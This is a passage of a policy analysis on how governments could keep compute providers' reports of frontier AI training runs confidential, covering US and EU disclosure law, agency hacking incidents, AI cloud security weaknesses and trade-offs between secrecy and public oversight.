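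Officials would learn about a company's largest projects months in advance through provider reports, and an administration could use that information to pressure a developer it disliked. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

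This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility. They had received a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and they removed the controls within three weeks. But they hadn't published a standard for such decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether they would have treated another company the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related concern about Executive Order 14409: the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, since they don't depend on developers for money, while government officials keep the final decision. This would make each review take longer, which is less of a problem when officials hear about a model at the start of training.

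Research centres could check the technical findings, but not whether officials had responded to them fairly. To make the responses checkable too, the agency could publish in advance which findings justify which responses, and record its reasons in each case. An inspector general could then compare how the agency had treated two developers with similar runs.

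## How can a government keep the reports confidential?

A government can forbid officials to publish the reports, limit who reads them, and store them separately from ordinary office systems. US law already punishes officials who leak business secrets, but parts of it protect the company that files a report better than the customer the report is about. Hackers are a bigger worry. Since 2023 they have broken into email accounts or computers at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and a bank regulator, so an agency should collect only information whose theft it could tolerate.

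### What is sensitive

A rival that saw Harrowgate Cloud's fictional notice about Lindel Labs could work out that Lindel's new model would take about three times as much computing as its last one and might reach customers in the second half of the year. The rival could then bring forward its own launch.

Investors would also want to see the reports, because news that a developer had moved a large run from one cloud provider to another could affect both providers' share prices. Companies withhold customer names even in financial filings, as SpaceX did with "Customer B". A provider's competitors could use its customer list to decide whom to approach.

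The entries most useful to a foreign intelligence service are the site that holds the model weights and the dates when the weights will be worth stealing. The report also names a contact at both companies, whom spies could target with phishing emails. Epoch AI already publishes the locations and likely users of the largest sites, so for a well-known developer the dates are more secret than the location.

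The agency's collection would be more sensitive than any single report because it would cover every provider. About 280 notices a year with ten entries each would fit in one spreadsheet, so a thief could steal them all by copying a single file.

### When the provider competes with its customer

Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom* notes that Anthropic leases computing from xAI, its direct competitor. Any provider in that position knows how many chips its rival has leased from it and for how long, whatever the law requires.

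A reporting duty could lead a compute provider to learn more about a customer that is also its rival. To judge whether a job is training, the provider would have to study the rival's power use and speed and record an estimate of its progress. The rule should forbid the provider to use that estimate for anything else, and should restrict it to compliance staff who don't work on the provider's own models. This would make the reports somewhat less accurate, since the model engineers are probably best able to interpret the readings. The customer could send its purpose and expected end date directly to the agency.

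### The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

BIS's September 2024 proposal relied on a confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The clause bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president considers confidential or that the person supplying it has asked to keep confidential. An official who deliberately violates the clause faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

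Under the clause, only the person supplying the information has the right to request secrecy, and in a provider report that person is the provider. If Oracle reported on OpenAI, OpenAI would have no such right. A regulation can close this gap by making reports confidential without a request, as the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to do for everything submitted under its rule.

The president can lift the protection by determining that secrecy is against the interest of national defence. The clause doesn't require the government to warn the company. It doesn't define "disclosed", so it is unclear whether BIS could pass a report to the FBI. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph about one agency's records that expressly banned disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. It removed the paragraph in 1992. Lawyers could argue that the general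 clause allows sharing between agencies, because Congress knew how to restrict it and didn't do so there, or that the clause forbids sharing, because "disclosed" covers every recipient.

The clause could also expire, because it is in a part of the Act that was due to end on 30 September 2026 (PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4564*). A stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The president signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

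Prosecutors can still bring cases over offences committed before a lapse. It is less clear whether the clause would apply to an official who leaked a report during a lapse, so a law on provider reports should have its own permanent confidentiality clause.

### Criminal penalties for officials

The Trade Secrets Act, a permanent law that appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, fills some of these gaps. It bars federal employees from revealing certain business information they learn at work unless the law authorises it. The protected information includes any company's operations, equipment and confidential statistics, so the law should protect a developer even when its provider filed the report. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and they must lose their jobs.

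The phrase about authorisation allows other laws to permit sharing. The Act also names only a few kinds of people outside government, so it might not cover contractors, such as the staff of a research centre hired to analyse the reports. If it doesn't, the agency would have to bind them by contract, and a breach of contract doesn't normally lead to prison.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

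The leading case on confidential commercial information began when a newspaper, the Argus Leader, requested figures on food-stamp spending at individual shops. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the government could withhold them. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Owners no longer had to show "substantial competitive harm". The Court didn't decide whether information can stay confidential without such an assurance, so an agency should include one in the reporting rule.

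Companies can weaken their claim to confidentiality by disclosing information themselves. Amazon announced the cluster it was building for Anthropic, so it could hardly claim that the cluster's existence was confidential, but it could still protect the dates of individual training runs.

Under a test Congress added in 2016, an agency can generally withhold information only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The Court had no reason to consider this test in *Argus Leader* because the dispute predated it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*. In a later case about a drug approval, an appeals court held that the protected interests are the submitter's commercial or financial ones (Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022)).

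That ruling fits provider reports badly because Oracle would be the submitter, but OpenAI would suffer most of the harm from disclosure. Oracle could argue that it would lose customers if their plans became public. That argument is probably enough, but a law that exempted the reports outright would be safer.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would exempt some reports from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The exemption covers reports by the organisations that would verify the largest developers' safety work. A 2009 amendment to FOIA requires newer laws that create such exemptions to cite FOIA's paragraph on statutory exemptions, but the bill cites only the section that contains it. Someone who wanted the records could challenge the exemption on that ground. The bill's section on incident reports and internal-use summaries has no exemption.

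### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

European law puts more of the rules in one place, Article 78 of the AI Act. The article requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it. They must also delete it when they no longer need it, which none of the American clauses described above requires.

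Article 78 sets no prison term, and it lets authorities decide what security is adequate. The EU's general law on access to documents also allows commercial secrets to be disclosed when there is an overriding public interest. The next table compares each law's rules on sharing information once an agency has it.

| Law | Other agencies | Legislature | Courts | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
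| Defense Production Act clause | Unclear | Unclear | No stated exception | Apparently only after a presidential finding |
| Trade Secrets Act | If the law authorises it | If the law authorises it | If the law authorises it | If the law authorises it |
| FOIA | No limit on sharing | Gives no right to withhold from Congress | Judges can inspect withheld records | No limit on sharing |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Commission and national authorities can exchange information | No specific rule | Duties under criminal law still apply | Regulators with a confidentiality agreement |

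A reporting law could include the same rule on disclosure to Congress that applies to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the U.S. Code, the FTC's confidentiality rules don't prevent disclosure to Congress or its committees, but the FTC must immediately tell a company about a request for its confidential material. The company can then ask the committee to keep the material private.

These American laws restrict officials, so they don't protect the provider's copy. A company suing Lindel could ask a court to order Harrowgate to hand over its reports, and the judge would decide who could see them.

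### The precedent of merger filings

Companies already give the US government plans at least as valuable as those the reports would reveal. Under the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, they must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies receive notice of roughly 2,000 deals a year. According to the FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 10*, the filings are exempt from FOIA, and officials may make them public only where relevant to an administrative or court proceeding. The law doesn't require them to warn the company before doing so.

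The FTC has defended these limits against state officials. In 1984 it refused to give four state attorneys general the filings on Texaco's purchase of Getty Oil, because the law mentions disclosure to Congress but not to states (OpenJurist's *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*). An appeals court agreed. Washington and Colorado have since passed laws that require some companies to send copies of their filings directly to the state.

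By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the same incident reports and internal-use summaries as the Commerce Department. Access at Commerce would be limited to staff with "a specific need to know", but if all 50 attorneys general opted in, 51 offices would hold the documents and that rule would bind only Commerce. Commerce could set rules for sending the reports securely, but compute providers' reports would be very hard to keep secret if they were shared as widely.

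Merger filings are a weaker precedent in other respects. Merging companies report their own deal, while a compute provider would report a customer's work. The companies also have a strong reason to file properly, because they can't complete the merger until they have filed and waited. Most large mergers become public within weeks, but a training run may need to stay confidential for a year, or much longer if the developer keeps the model for its own use.

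### Breaches of US economic agencies

Prison terms may deter officials from leaking but do little to stop foreign hackers. Three known breaches affected offices that do similar work or would probably handle the reports. The table's 2023 figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, and the rest come from Bloomberg.

| Agency | When | What the hackers reached |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and State Departments | May and June 2023 | The Commerce Secretary's mailbox, among others, and about 60,000 State Department emails |
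| Treasury | Discovered December 2024 | More than 400 computers and 3,000 unclassified files, including material on sanctions and foreign investment |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator | 2023 to February 2025 | About 150,000 emails from around 100 accounts, including sensitive details of banks' finances |

The first two attacks came through suppliers. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge access to email accounts. The State Department noticed because it kept unusually detailed logs. In 2024, hackers stole a key from BeyondTrust, a company that provided remote technical support to the Treasury.

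After the third breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused some of their electronic sharing with the regulator, Bloomberg reported. Compute providers might react the same way, and the agency would lose its early notice of training runs.

Fourteen months after the 2023 breach became public, BIS nevertheless proposed that companies send their quarterly notices to a Commerce Department email address. In the proposal, it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Even a notice confirming only that a company planned a training run above the threshold would have been worth stealing.

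### Weak separation at AI clouds

Some of this information is already at risk at the providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 AI cloud companies and 32 clusters between April and July. All three authors work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates such companies.

One provider gave each customer a dashboard that was supposed to show only that customer's machines, but the dashboard relied on a key that could read every customer's records. Testers could see how busy other customers' chips were, the names of some of their projects, and who was renting from companies that resold capacity. The customers included banks, AI research institutions and the country's national intelligence agency.

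At another provider, a basic network query returned 532 computer names and connection points, and the names revealed other customers. A third provider ran software more than two years out of date on machines that customers shared, and the testers were able to run code inside a second customer account they had set up there. Nanos and colleagues say that every provider either confirmed in writing that it had fixed its problems or let them verify the fix.

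Frontier developers usually rent whole machines and give the provider's staff only limited access, so these flaws would mostly have exposed smaller customers. But an agency would learn the most from reports on little-known customers, who may well rent from smaller clouds.

A reporting duty could increase the risk of a leak if providers kept more usage records in their existing monitoring systems. The rule should require providers to store the reports, and the measurements they are based on, where no customer account can access them.

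### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | A thief gets less | Officials must ask for some details later |
| Codes for customers, with the names stored elsewhere | Hides little-known customers | Analysts can't recognise a developer without the list of names |
| Access by need | Fewer people can leak | Officials elsewhere may miss a connection |
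| Logs of every viewing | Helps catch leakers and hackers | Staff time to check the logs |
| Trading bans for staff | Officials can't profit from a report | Harder to recruit from industry |
| Deletion dates | Limits how much a thief can take | Less history for comparing runs |
| Isolated storage | Blocks most remote attacks | Slower filing and consultation |
| Totals for outsiders | Protects individual companies | Other offices can't tell which run to ask about |

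Replacing customers' names with codes protects stored reports better than reports in use. The agency would also have to store the site separately, because anyone who follows the industry could guess who was using 400,000 chips in Texas. Software can check the arithmetic without the name or the site, but an analyst needs the name for almost everything after that.

Published totals can also reveal how much computing a single company did. If an agency announced that two developers had performed 9 × 10²⁶ operations last quarter, a developer that had performed 4 × 10²⁶ could subtract its own share and learn that its rival had performed 5 × 10²⁶. With three developers, it would learn only the combined figure for the other two. The agency could publish totals as ranges once a year and leave out any group with fewer than three companies.

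The Defense Production Act already makes it a crime for officials to use confidential information to speculate on commodity exchanges, but it doesn't cover trading in shares. General insider-trading law does, though prosecutors may struggle to prove that an official traded because of a report. The agency could avoid this problem by forbidding staff who see the reports to own shares in individual developers, compute providers or chip companies.

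The office could delete only part of each report. Once a model is public, officials may still want the customer, dates and total operations to compare with the developer's next run. The site and contacts are less useful to them but would still help a spy, so the office could delete those details a year after release. US agencies need an approved schedule before they destroy federal records, so the office would have to get one before it received the first report.

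Isolated storage takes the most effort to run. An analyst might have to go to a separate room to read a notice and couldn't forward it to a colleague at CAISI, the testing office. That could use up part of the two working days suggested for checking a report. Isolated storage also isn't completely secure, since Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US systems, according to an official quoted by the Associated Press.

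A small office would do best to start with a secure filing site, access limited to people who need the reports, and detailed logs. These measures would slow the work very little, and the filing site would keep the notices out of ordinary email. The FRONTIER Act's rule on access is a reasonable legal basis for them, but its section on these reports doesn't require logs or set deletion dates for Commerce's copies.

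### Secrecy and public checks

Confidentiality also shields the agency from public scrutiny. If nobody outside the agency could see the reports, the public would have no way to find out that officials had ignored a warning or used a report to pressure a company they disliked.

In his partial dissent in *Argus Leader*, Justice Breyer would have required proof that disclosure would genuinely harm the economic or business interests of the information's owner, so that government and business could not keep records secret simply because both wanted to. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the decision has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, and notes that journalists and watchdog groups use FOIA requests to expose health risks and failures of oversight.

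Breyer's test would still protect most reports on current training runs, because the harm from releasing them is easy to show. Harm is much harder to show three years later, when newer models have probably replaced the one in the report. A law could then make the customer's name, the dates and the total operations public unless the company showed that release would still cause harm.

Congress would need information sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would send it a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. The report would reveal trends but wouldn't let Congress judge how officials had handled a particular company. To judge that, an inspector general and a few members of the relevant committees would need to see complete reports and the logs of who had read them. The agency could also publish how many reports it had received, how often it had shared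 one with another office, and whether it had suffered a breach.

The developer should normally be able to see what its provider has reported. It already knows the facts, so showing it the report reveals little, and it is more likely than any official to notice a mistake. Officials could delay showing the report when they suspect the customer is a front for someone else.
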